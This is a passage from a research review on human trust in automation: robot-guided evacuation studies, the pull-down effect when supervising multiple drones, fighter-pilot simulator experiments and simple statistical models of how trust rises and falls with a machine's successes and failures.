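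Trust scores rose among those who saw good driving and fell among those who saw bad driving, and both effects were large. So half an hour of video is enough to change people's opinion of a machine they have never encountered. But both groups were rating the same category of vehicle, and their answers depended on which clips Jin and colleagues showed them. A developer who shows operators a film of a swarm's best flights and then asks about trust will mostly be measuring their reaction to the film.

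Viewers could see each other's comments and reactions during the videos, so the study combined video with a form of watching others. Jin and colleagues point out that both groups shared this social setting, so it cannot by itself explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. It could, however, have made both changes larger. Similarly, a pilot who watches a demonstration among impressed colleagues may trust the system more than if she had watched alone.

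In the second session, everyone watched either a power plant or a robotic assembly line working well. People who had seen the bad driving tended to finish with more trust in the new system than people who had seen the good driving, although only one of the two groups differed significantly from the others. Jin and colleagues suggest that the bad video lowered expectations, which the next system exceeded. Order also mattered in Davis's study, where students favoured whichever graphics program they met first. Anyone who uses demonstrations to compare two swarm interfaces should vary which one people see first.

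None of Jin and colleagues' participants went on to ride in an automated vehicle, so the study shows that trust responds to video, but not whether people who become more trusting after a video stay more trusting after a ride.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Experiments with robots that guide people out of buildings allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have studied similar choices on a screen and in a real building. Researchers also record what people do in these experiments, so they can test whether the screen version can stand in for real use when measuring reliance as well as trust.

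*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments in which people had to find their way out of a maze resembling an office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit. The second-round results cover people who had used the robot in the first round, with 30 for each kind of guidance.

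In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of $1 per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. Of the 60 people whom the robot had guided badly, 42 used it again, though only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it. Some used it again out of curiosity, and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

The second experiment, with 129 people, replaced the bonus with an imaginary emergency in which participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". Of the 60 people who had received bad guidance, 31 used the robot again, compared with 29 of the 30 who had received good guidance. Participants' stated trust also matched their behavior more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 in the second round, compared with 0.42 in the bonus version. People seem to have taken the choice more seriously in the imaginary emergency than when a dollar was at stake.

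In the emergency version, 70% of people initially accepted the robot, compared with 85% in the other version. Many explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. But the danger may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments recruited people separately and the emergency robot had signs and waving arms.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner then used a virtual office in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. In the two basic conditions, 71% of the 56 people who had been led by the direct route followed the robot, compared with 24% of the 58 who had been led on a detour. The full analysis covered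 319 people, most of them in conditions where the robot tried to win back trust.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a real building filled with artificial smoke while fire alarms sounded. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes before. From the earlier results, one would have expected most of that half not to follow it.

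Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot that led people to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. On some runs, the robot first took them into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While they sat in the conference room with the door closed, smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off the alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

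The table compares how many people followed or used the robot in the four experiments.

| Setting | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online maze with a bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Online maze as an emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Online office with a fire alarm | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the last row, even though the row is based on few people. If each of the 13 people who had received bad guidance had a 24% probability of following, as in the virtual office, all 13 would have followed about once in 100 million experiments (0.24^13). At the emergency maze's 52%, all 13 would have followed about once in 5,000. The true rate in the building could still be below 100%, since a rate of 79% would produce 13 out of 13 about one time in 20.

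The results from the simulations and the building differ mainly for the robot that had failed. The figure for the simulated office is 29 percentage points below the building's after good guidance and 76 points below it after bad guidance. A rescue service that used an online simulation might predict roughly correctly whether operators would rely on a swarm that works well, but be badly wrong about what they would do after it had made a mistake.

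The researchers were wrong in this way. They had studied more than 1,000 people in simulated evacuations, and they expected people to stop following an untrustworthy robot. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Paul Robinette told the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Their forecast is better documented than most, but it was about other people's behaviour, and nobody asked the 26 participants beforehand what they would do.

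### Why the building gave a different answer

Feeling present in the building may have made people act differently. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* connects realism with the fight-or-flight response, which affects decisions but occurs only when people believe they may be in danger. A countdown on a laptop is unlikely to trigger that response. If this is the explanation, virtual reality should reproduce real behaviour more closely than a screen does.

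Some evidence suggests that simulation can come close to real use. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that repeated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual building. People followed a robot to a location and read an article until an alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant exit instead of nearer, familiar ones. Their choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot closely matched the results from the physical building.

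The researchers' summary of the replication mentions no earlier mistakes by the robot, but the online and physical studies had differed when the robot had made earlier mistakes. People nearly always follow a guide robot in physical experiments of this kind. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) found that about 95% did so. A simulation in which nearly everyone follows the robot will therefore match the physical results, even if it would be wrong about what makes people stop following.

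Virtual reality has also produced realistic responses to other emergencies. Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, staged a mock knife attack in a sports hall and in a virtual copy of it. In the hall, an actor burst in and tried to touch participants, who believed that his touch would cost them most of a £40 payment. Participants in the two versions reported almost identical psychological responses, and their movements differed little. The study involved no robot, so it supports using virtual reality to produce fear and flight but is weaker evidence about trust.

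Evidence from other studies is mixed. Shipman and colleagues describe a hotel evacuation shown on an ordinary screen, in which exit choices matched real ones in some scenarios but not in others. In another project, people wearing headsets behaved much like people in a real building, while people in a room with images projected on its walls behaved very differently, although both setups surrounded them with the scene. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) found that people responded to a fire alarm in largely the same way in real and virtual rooms. *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making* (Zhang, Paes and colleagues) notes that few studies have systematically compared immersive and screen-based versions, so it is hard to say how much immersion itself contributes.

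Headset studies usually differ from online ones in more than immersion. Participants normally come to a laboratory, where they meet a researcher, and they are likely to be from the same university as the participants in a physical trial. If a headset study's results closely match those from a real building, the similar participants and the researcher's presence could be part of the reason.

Social pressure may well have influenced the people in the building. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations that the researchers considered, including that people followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. They may also have known that they were in no real danger. Someone taking part at home on a laptop has nobody present to be polite to. But some people in the building stopped following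 the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Those errors should have made little difference if they had been following only to please the researchers.

In a further test with a few more people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But smoke filled the hallway people had entered through, so the robot's route may just have looked safer than the familiar one. If so, following the robot showed less trust in it than the study's title implies. People in the virtual office had no comparable reason to avoid the marked exit.

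The difference between the samples is a weaker explanation. Most of the volunteers in the building were college students, while the online participants were in their early thirties on average, and students may trust technology more readily. But the students would have to be extraordinarily trusting to raise the share of followers from 24% online to 100% in the building. Feldhütter and colleagues' participants were also young, and their trust in a self-driving car averaged only about 5 out of 7.

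Payment explains little of the contrast with the virtual office, where people were told that their pay did not depend on their route, but it may explain some of the difference between the two mazes. The bonus was so small that people could give it up to satisfy their curiosity about the robot, and only about half of them ranked money as their main motivation. Robinette and colleagues concluded that small sums may be a poor way to create risk in experiments like these. Higher stakes also do not consistently raise or lower reliance. People abandoned the failed robot more often when the maze became an imaginary emergency, but nobody did when the emergency involved real smoke.

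What people were thinking about when the alarm went off may matter as much as any of this. Just before the alarm in the virtual office, participants had to say whether the robot had done a good job and explain their answer, which would have reminded them of any detour. In the building, they had been reading an unrelated article. The timing of the robot's messages in the virtual office also mattered. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference right after the detour, but when the robot displayed either one during the alarm, people followed it about as often as a robot that had never made a mistake. The message "This exit is closer" also worked, although the exit was no closer than the marked one.

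So even on a screen, a few words at the moment of decision could influence people more than the robot's past performance. A brightly lit robot in front of a smoke-filled hallway may have had the same effect on people in the building. This would explain both sets of results without assuming that one group was more trusting than the other, but Robinette and colleagues did not design their study to test it.

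People did not always notice that the robot had failed. When Robinette and colleagues tested different faults for the maze, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit before they realised anything was wrong. Others did not understand that a robot stuck against a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these faults and kept the ones that people recognised. This made the experiment clearer, but it means the online figures describe reactions to obvious failures.

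To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit all participants in the same way, assign them at random to a screen, a headset or a building, and have the same robot make the same mistake in each setting. Just before the alarm, they could ask half of each group about the robot's performance. They could also keep the smoke away from the familiar exit. A week before the experiment, they could describe the situation to every participant, ask what they would do, and later compare each person's forecast with what that person did. Fighter pilots supervising simulated drones, or operators in a staged trial of a swarm, could be asked the same question in advance with almost no extra work.

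## Professional operators who have used drone teams and flight automation

Fighter pilots have supervised teams of simulated drones, and search-and-rescue workers have tried a prototype display for running a fleet. Nobody seems to have asked either group beforehand how much they expected to trust the drones. Their reactions can still be compared with what the six single-drone operators expected of swarms, starting with the worry that one failing drone would undermine trust in the others.

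### The pull-down effect

Researchers distinguish between component-specific trust, where a person judges each part of a system by its own record, and system-wide trust, where the person judges the parts together, so one part's mistakes lower trust in all of them. Suppose one of the mountain-rescue officer's eight drones reports a rock as a person three times in a row. If she then starts double-checking the other seven, which have made no mistakes, her behaviour fits the pull-down effect, because one drone's errors have lowered her trust in the reliable ones.

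*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known early experiment, by Keller and Rice. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. When one aid was unreliable, participants also trusted the reliable one less. Because the unreliable aid made up half the system, later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one unreliable aid. The effect persisted even with eight gauges, when one aid was right 70% of the time and the average across all eight was above 96%. False alarms reduced trust more than missed faults did.

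Older experiments found the opposite. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe how Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could change without affecting trust in the other two. Perhaps people find it easier to judge parts separately when the parts do visibly different jobs, like a pump and a heater, than when they are a row of similar gauges.

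When one drone in a team is unreliable, people usually trust the others less too. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four simulated drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and participants had information about the drones' performance, they rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were always right. They also checked the drones' labels more often and spent longer doing so.

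*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives more detail about what appears to be the same experiment, with 161 students. The drones flew to their targets without help, and a student could either accept a drone's label or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Three of the four drones were always right. The fourth was always right for some students and right 70% of the time for the others. Half of the conditions gave students each drone's accuracy in advance and feedback after every response.

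Students who had an inaccurate drone but didn't know each drone's accuracy trusted all four drones about equally. This may have been reasonable rather than biased, because a student who notices some wrong labels but can't tell which drone made them has no better estimate of each drone's accuracy than the average, which was 92.5%. Students who knew each drone's accuracy rated the bad drone differently from the good ones, but they didn't perform better. Their lower trust in the good drones is harder to justify, since they knew how accurate those drones were.

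Making the drones look different doesn't seem to help much. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which half the participants worked with four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes, and one bad drone still reduced trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues tested voices instead, by having 82 students use a simulated phone app that adjusted the lights in four rooms of a house. At first the automation always worked, and then in one room it worked only 60% of the time. When a single voice assistant ran all four rooms, trust changed for every room. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty one.

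The students' behavior was less affected than their ratings. Whether they heard one voice or four, they used the automation less only in the faulty room. A researcher who had only the single-voice group's ratings would have expected reliance to fall in more rooms than it did. But wrongly set lights in an imaginary dining room had no real consequences, and a pilot who has begun to doubt seven working drones may well start checking them.

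People also show the pull-down effect when they only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and another 120 to picture a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Compared with groups who read the same stories without the fault, those who read about the masks trusted devices such as the autopilot and the landing gear less, and those who read about the fuel light trusted devices such as the brakes and the power steering less. People who said they felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, and these feelings accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people.

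These readers did not know how the other devices performed, so they may have relied on the one thing they did know. A pilot who watches three drones hold formation while a fourth drifts has evidence about all four. Rice and colleagues asked whether trained operators such as pilots would respond the same way.

### Thirteen fighter pilots in a simulator

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues studied that question with 13 experienced fighter pilots, both active and retired, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. Dolan reports that each pilot sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four drones in each of six scenarios. The pilot had to watch for errors, report anything unusual, and at the end choose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone.

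Mator and Piper, two members of the research team, described the procedure in more detail in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, while they were still collecting data. The unreliable drone lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, pilots said which drone had made an error, how serious the error was, how willing they would be to rely on the drones, and how mentally demanding each had been.

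Each pilot therefore encountered 24 drones. Four were unreliable, 12 were reliable but flew alongside an unreliable one, and eight flew in scenarios without errors. If the pull-down effect had occurred, the pilots would have trusted the 12 less than the eight, but Lyons and his colleagues found no significant difference of this kind. The pilots reported a significantly higher workload from the unreliable drones than from the reliable ones, and less workload from drones they trusted more.

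The researchers had also expected that differences between the drones might protect trust in the good ones. In some scenarios all four drones had the same name, either "Snake" or "Lion", and others had two of each, supposedly with different abilities. Mixing the types made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that he was surprised, but that the mission may not have given the pilots enough reason to care which type they were using.

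A study of 13 pilots can reveal a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one. If the pull-down effect lowers pilots' trust by an average of half a point on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 point between pilots, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings for the two kinds of reliable drone would detect it only about 38% of the time. The average drop would have to be about 0.85 points for 13 pilots to reveal it 80% of the time. The researchers had several ratings from each pilot, which may have improved these odds somewhat, but a non-significant result from such a small group is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Lyons described the sample as pretty small and called for replication.

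The study also does not show that experience protected the pilots, because no students flew the same scenarios. The type of error may matter as much as who the participants are. A drone that falls behind in formation is easy to see, and the error is easy to attribute to that drone. The controller also pointed it out to any pilot who missed it. A wrong label on a photograph is harder to notice and is stronger evidence about whether the drone can do its job. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving pilots and students the same two errors.

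In an interview at the end of the study, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they would trust a drone of the same type in a similar future mission, and then whether they would trust one of a different type. This comes close to asking for a trust forecast. The pilots had already used the drones, so their answers would not have been hypothetical trust. If the same pilots came back for another mission, researchers could check those answers with very little extra work.

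### When drones depend on one another

The fighter pilots' drones flew as a team, but the pilot could judge each one separately. In a swarm, drones adjust to their neighbours, which makes it harder to tell which one is at fault. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, describe a common rule by which each drone sets its velocity partly by averaging its own with those of the drones in range:

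new velocity = (own velocity + sum of neighbours' velocities) / (number of neighbours + 1)

Suppose six drones fly in the same direction within range of one another, five at 5 metres per second and one with a worn motor at 2. After one round of averaging, the rule gives each healthy drone a speed of (5 × 5 + 2) / 6, or 4.5 metres per second. Further rounds would slow the healthy drones more, unless the parts of the controller that steer towards the destination compensated. An operator who sees the whole group slow down and trusts all of it less is right about the group's performance, even though five of the six drones are working properly. To address this, Pang and Liu have the operator score her trust in each drone, and make the other drones give less weight to those with low scores.

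Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how many drones in a swarm had deteriorated and asked people online how willing they would be to rely on it. Willingness fell as more drones deteriorated, even after the researchers allowed for how many targets the swarm found. People also thought a swarm with more deteriorated drones was worse at finding targets and exploring the terrain. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* recommends showing operators both the swarm's performance and its condition, so that they don't give up on a swarm that still works or overtrust one that doesn't.

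Lower trust in the other drones can also be correct when they share software. In an invented example, each drone has a 2% chance of a damaged camera on any given day, and there is a 2% chance that a bad software update has blinded all of them. Before take-off, the officer should put the chance that a particular drone is blind at about 4%. If she then discovers that one drone is blind, the update is about as likely to be the cause as a damaged camera, and the chance that the next drone is also blind rises to about 51%. She would be overtrusting the other drones if she trusted them as much as before.

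Blaming too many drones for an error, or too few, is expensive for the operator of a commercial fleet. Biltekoff, Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *System-Wide Error Attribution in Multi-Vehicle Operations*, point out that blaming a whole group for one vehicle's error could ground aircraft that have nothing wrong with them, while blaming one vehicle for a shared fault leaves unsafe aircraft flying. Experiments on the pull-down effect usually make every part except the faulty one perfectly reliable, so any loss of trust in the others counts as an error. Real operators don't know that their other drones are reliable, so a pilot who judges each drone separately will not always be better calibrated than one who doesn't.

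### The operators' expectations beside the results

The six single-drone operators expected trouble from a single failure, feared overload and wanted to see the swarm's status. One also thought that trust would grow with use. These expectations can be compared with results from people who have supervised several drones. The people, machines and questions all differ, so the comparison shows whether the expectations were reasonable, but not whether the six men could predict their own trust.

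The evidence is divided on whether one faulty drone lowers trust in the others. Students lost trust in reliable drones after one proved inaccurate, and people who rated a deteriorating swarm trusted it less. The fighter pilots, who fly or used to fly for a living, are the closest match to the six operators. They showed no significant loss of trust in the other drones, but they found the faulty one more demanding. The worry about having to handle one stray drone while managing the rest was about attention as much as trust, and the pilots' workload ratings suggest that it was reasonable.

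The fear of overload has more support, some of it from people who do the job rescue swarms are meant for. Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, tested a simulated swarm with ten Swedish professionals from the police, the sea rescue society and other organisations. The professionals had used drones for about four years on average, and nine had formal drone pilot training. After a short training session by video call, they ran two searches of about ten minutes each. In one search but not the other, a map helped them by showing where the missing person was most likely to be.

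The professionals found the prototype useful and interesting but stressful and demanding, largely because they had so little time to learn it. They found it hard to monitor several drones at once, and some suggested that four or five would be manageable. They formed that opinion in about twenty minutes, and Ahlskog and colleagues did not compare fleets of different sizes. The fighter pilots each had four drones, so their workload ratings don't show how many would be too many either.

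It is less clear how much trust and workload affect each other. The fighter pilots reported less workload from drones they trusted, and *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload* also found that trust helped explain how much workload people felt when automation failed. Trust may reduce workload because people check less. But a drone that behaves badly lowers trust and creates more work, which would produce the same pattern even if trust did not reduce workload.

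The prototype already showed status information, including the drones' batteries, flight paths, camera pictures and messages. Ahlskog and colleagues froze the screen at unexpected moments and asked the professionals what was going on, such as which drone had detected an object or how many were flying. The professionals answered 54% of the questions correctly. Some questions tested memory more than understanding, such as one about the colour of the latest message. Even so, operators can fail to take in information that is on the screen.

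The professionals complained that messages came too often and disappeared too soon. One asked for warnings to stay on the screen until dismissed. One of the six operators had warned against giving people too much information, and he seems to have been right.

The two groups differed on control. One of the six had wanted the system to manage itself as far as possible. The Swedish professionals used a swarm that did manage itself, and they were frustrated that they could do little except land a drone in an emergency or abort the mission. One wanted to choose between sending a drone home and landing it at once when its battery ran low. Another wanted to stop a drone over a possible sighting and take a closer look. These were different people, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but operators may find it hard to foresee how much control they will want before they have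 used such a system.

Ahlskog and colleagues write in their summary that the probability map increased trust, but their detailed results barely support this. Participants rated 12 statements about trust after each search, and only one rating differed significantly between the two searches. It concerned benevolence, the belief that a system acts in the user's interest. If the map had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12). Ratings of the swarm's ability hardly changed. The professionals liked the map, and several suggested ways to improve it, so it may be worth displaying even if it doesn't increase trust.

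Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, found that trust rose or fell with the quality of the drones' advice, rather than simply growing with use as forecast. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience worked with four drones, whose combined sensors indicated whether each of five radar signals was a real target or a decoy. After each decision, participants received a report on whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet throughout the mission, and the rating scale blinked if they left it for more than 45 seconds.

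Pilots and beginners together reported average trust of 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad advice. They also followed the advice more often when it was good. The pilots scored higher on a questionnaire about their general propensity to trust technology, but they were also about 17 years older on average, and older participants tended to score higher.

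Scielzo and Lin, whose employer makes flight simulators and paid for the study, conclude that the accuracy of the early advice anchored participants' trust. When the first three pieces of advice were good and the last two bad, trust stayed about as high as when all five were good. But most of the advice in that mission was good, so participants may have judged it by how much was right. A mission with three good and three bad pieces, in either order, would separate the two explanations. The test should also be repeated because the paper's text and its table of conditions give different orders for the advice in two missions.

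Trust seemed to start afresh with each mission rather than grow steadily. But the whole session lasted only two hours, and the quality of the advice changed from one mission to the next. Trust would have a better chance to build up if a swarm performed equally well every week. A fairer version of the operator's forecast would be that trust grows with use if the swarm keeps working, just as people's trust grew in cars and robots that they used without any failures.

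People can also come to trust a drone they have not used. In another experiment, 64 people worked in pairs on a simulated threat-detection task with two drones of different reliability. They rated drones they had dealt with themselves and drones they knew only through their partner, and trust in the drones passed from one partner to the other. Whether the partners were friends or strangers made no significant difference to this effect, although friends trusted each other much more. A pilot who joins a team that has flown a swarm for a year may therefore trust or distrust the swarm before her first flight because her teammates do.

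Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) say it is still unclear how closely trust ratings match reliance in aviation. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, people's answers to a trust questionnaire after each mission correlated at 0.48 with how often they had followed the drones' advice, but the trust ratings they entered during missions did not correlate significantly with it. The 0.48 correlation pools missions with good and bad advice. Good advice raised both trust and the share of advice people followed, so the correlation does not show that the people who trusted the drones most also relied on them most.

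All these experiments used simulations. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports a US Navy view that simulation is not enough, and that "there has to be some element of live flight" before a pilot will trust a drone to use weapons or carry out her orders. The speaker accepted that simulation would play a part, because the drones may fly dozens or hundreds of miles away, where their pilot never sees them. The pilot would then see the real mission on a screen, much as in the simulator, and live flight would mainly add the knowledge that the aircraft is real.

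### A system that almost never acts

Operators of drone teams have something to judge every minute. Pilots have far less chance to judge the automatic ground-collision system in US Air Force fighters such as the F-16, because it intervenes on very few flights. The system monitors where the aircraft is heading and, if it is about to hit the ground, takes over, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot.

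Researchers first studied the system with the experimental test pilots who had helped to develop it. Their case study concluded that the design suited pilots' culture and the Air Force's mission, so operational pilots might come to trust it appropriately. It attributed this to the system's reputation, how well pilots could understand what it was doing, how suspicious they were of automation, and how the organisations behind it communicated with one another, among other things. The nature of the job, which the researchers described as high in risk but low in vulnerability, also mattered.

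The researchers made this prediction about trust before most pilots had the system, but they were predicting how other people would feel. Later, when the system was in regular service, 142 operational fighter pilots answered an online survey about their attitudes to it. Their trust was related to their own characteristics, the situation and what they had learned about the system, much as Hoff and Bashir's layers would suggest. The survey did not follow the test pilots or ask the operational pilots what they had expected, so it cannot show whether anyone had predicted their own trust correctly.

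Only about 12% of the 142 pilots, or roughly 17, had experienced an activation. It is not obvious whether to call the trust of the other 125 or so hypothetical or experienced. They had flown with the system, but it had never taken over their aircraft, which is the one thing it exists to do. In that respect, they were in nearly the same position as someone who had only read about it.

Such a pilot has only seen the system not intervene. Each flight without an intervention rightly makes her a little more confident that the system won't take over the controls during a normal low pass, which would be dangerous. But these flights are no evidence that it would save her, because a system that had been accidentally disconnected wouldn't intervene either.

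A pilot whom the system has never rescued can know its purpose and understand something of its process, in Lee and See's terms, but she has no experience of its performance in a rescue. She can judge that from test results and from colleagues whom the system has saved, which may be why reputation mattered to the test pilots. Because the system acts so rarely, these sources give her better evidence than her own flying could. If the test results are sound, her trust may be as well calibrated as that of a pilot who has felt the system take over.

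Comparing pilots who have had an activation with those who haven't would help to show how the experience affects trust, but a survey of this size could detect only a large difference. If pilots' trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the averages of the 17 and 125 pilots would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the survey to have a good chance of detecting it. The groups might also differ for other reasons, since pilots who train at low level are more likely to set the system off. Researchers would do better to question every pilot when the system is installed and follow up with those it later rescues.

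A pilot has far more to judge when an autonomous agent flies the aircraft throughout a fight than when a system acts only in an emergency. In one experiment, nine evaluation pilots carried out a separate mission task in real flight while such an agent controlled their own aircraft in simulated dogfights. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) notes that handing over the flying is meant to free pilots for other work, yet they must still divide their attention between that work and checking that the autopilot is safe. Pilots have to watch the agent to learn from what it does, so a pilot who trusts it enough to look away will miss some of the evidence about whether to trust it.

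## What operators learn from use, and what they miss

If a pilot's trust in a swarm rises from 3 to 6 over her first month with it, the 6 is based on more evidence than the 3 but may not be better calibrated. She has seen only part of what the swarm did, and she may have been lucky in what she saw or given some events too much weight. Whether her calibration improves depends on how people learn from a machine's successes and failures.

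### How each success or failure changes trust

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people looked at 150 pictures and then picked 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. After each guess, an automated aid recommended one of the two, and the person could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

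Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took about three correct pieces of advice to offset a wrong one. By the end, after prompt feedback on 40 decisions, people's trust broadly followed the aid's reliability, averaging 57 with the least reliable aid, 74 with the middle one and 82 with the most reliable.

People also judged the aid by how their own decisions turned out. Their trust fell 5.0 points after wrong advice if they had abandoned a correct answer to follow it, but only 3.7 if they had kept their own answer and were right. Similarly, a pilot might lose less trust in a swarm that misses a walker if a farmer happens to find him than if he dies, although the swarm's failure is the same in both cases.

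Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this kind of learning with a formula. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and equals

trust = α / (α + β)

where α is a running total of a person's good experience with the machine and β a running total of the bad. Their starting values represent the trust she brings with her. Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β, which for most people is larger. In the invented run below, a pilot starts with α at 3 and β at 2. A success adds 1, a failure adds 3, and the swarm fails on every tenth flight.

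| Flights so far | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 1, a success | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 9, all successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 10, with the first failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 21 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 20, with the second failure | 21 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 99 | 93 | 29 | 0.76 |
| 100, with the tenth failure | 93 | 32 | 0.74 |

The first failure lowers trust by 0.15, but the tenth failure lowers it by only 0.02 because the totals have grown and one more event hardly changes them. A researcher would record trust of 0.86 after the ninth flight and 0.71 after the tenth, so a single forecast could match only one of those ratings.

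The pilot's starting point also matters less and less. A colleague who began with α at 1 and β at 4, and so with trust of only 0.20, would reach 0.73 after the same 100 flights. If the swarm's success rate is r, trust eventually settles at

r × (success weight) / (r × (success weight) + (1 − r) × (failure weight))

which here is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Someone who gave failures the same weight as successes would settle at 0.90, and someone who gave them six times the weight would settle at 0.60. Pilots who have seen exactly the same flights can therefore end up with different levels of trust, each of them perfectly stable.

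Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. Each person gave 100 trust ratings. The formula used the first ten, and one more every ten trials, to predict the rest. The typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions were poor for people whose trust swung up and down. Four others gave very low ratings almost throughout, whatever the drones did, so Guo and Yang could probably have predicted those ratings accurately without any information about the drones.

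The formula assumes that the machine's reliability stays constant and that people learn the result of each task immediately. Suppose that after the pilot's 100 flights, winter fog makes the swarm fail half the time. After ten flights in the fog, her trust would have dropped only from 0.74 to 0.68, although it would eventually settle at 0.25. The trust of a newcomer who had flown only ten times before the fog would drop from 0.71 to 0.46 over the same period. A real pilot can see the fog and may react faster than the formula predicts, but long experience under the old conditions could make her slower to accept that the swarm has become worse.

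### What a hundred clean flights can show

When failures are rare, a pilot may fly for months without seeing one. If each flight has the same chance p of a serious failure, and flights are independent, the chance of n flights without any is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean flights, the failure rate could still be about 3%, since about one pilot in 20 would have a clean record with a swarm that failed that often. She would need 3,000 clean flights to lower the bound to one failure in 1,000, which would take nearly 29 years at two flights a week.

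Trust can grow much faster than this evidence justifies. In the formula, 20 clean flights would raise the same pilot's trust from 0.60 to 0.92. But a swarm that fails on 14% of flights could also produce 20 clean ones, and after enough flights with that swarm, her trust would settle at about 0.67.

Luck also makes pilots' trust differ. If 50 pilots each flew 100 times with swarms that have a serious failure on 2% of flights, about seven pilots would see no failures and about seven would see four or more. If they all started with the same attitude and learned in the same way, those who saw none would finish with trust of 0.98, and those who saw four would finish with 0.88. The combined record of all 5,000 flights would be a better guide to the failure rate than any one pilot's experience.

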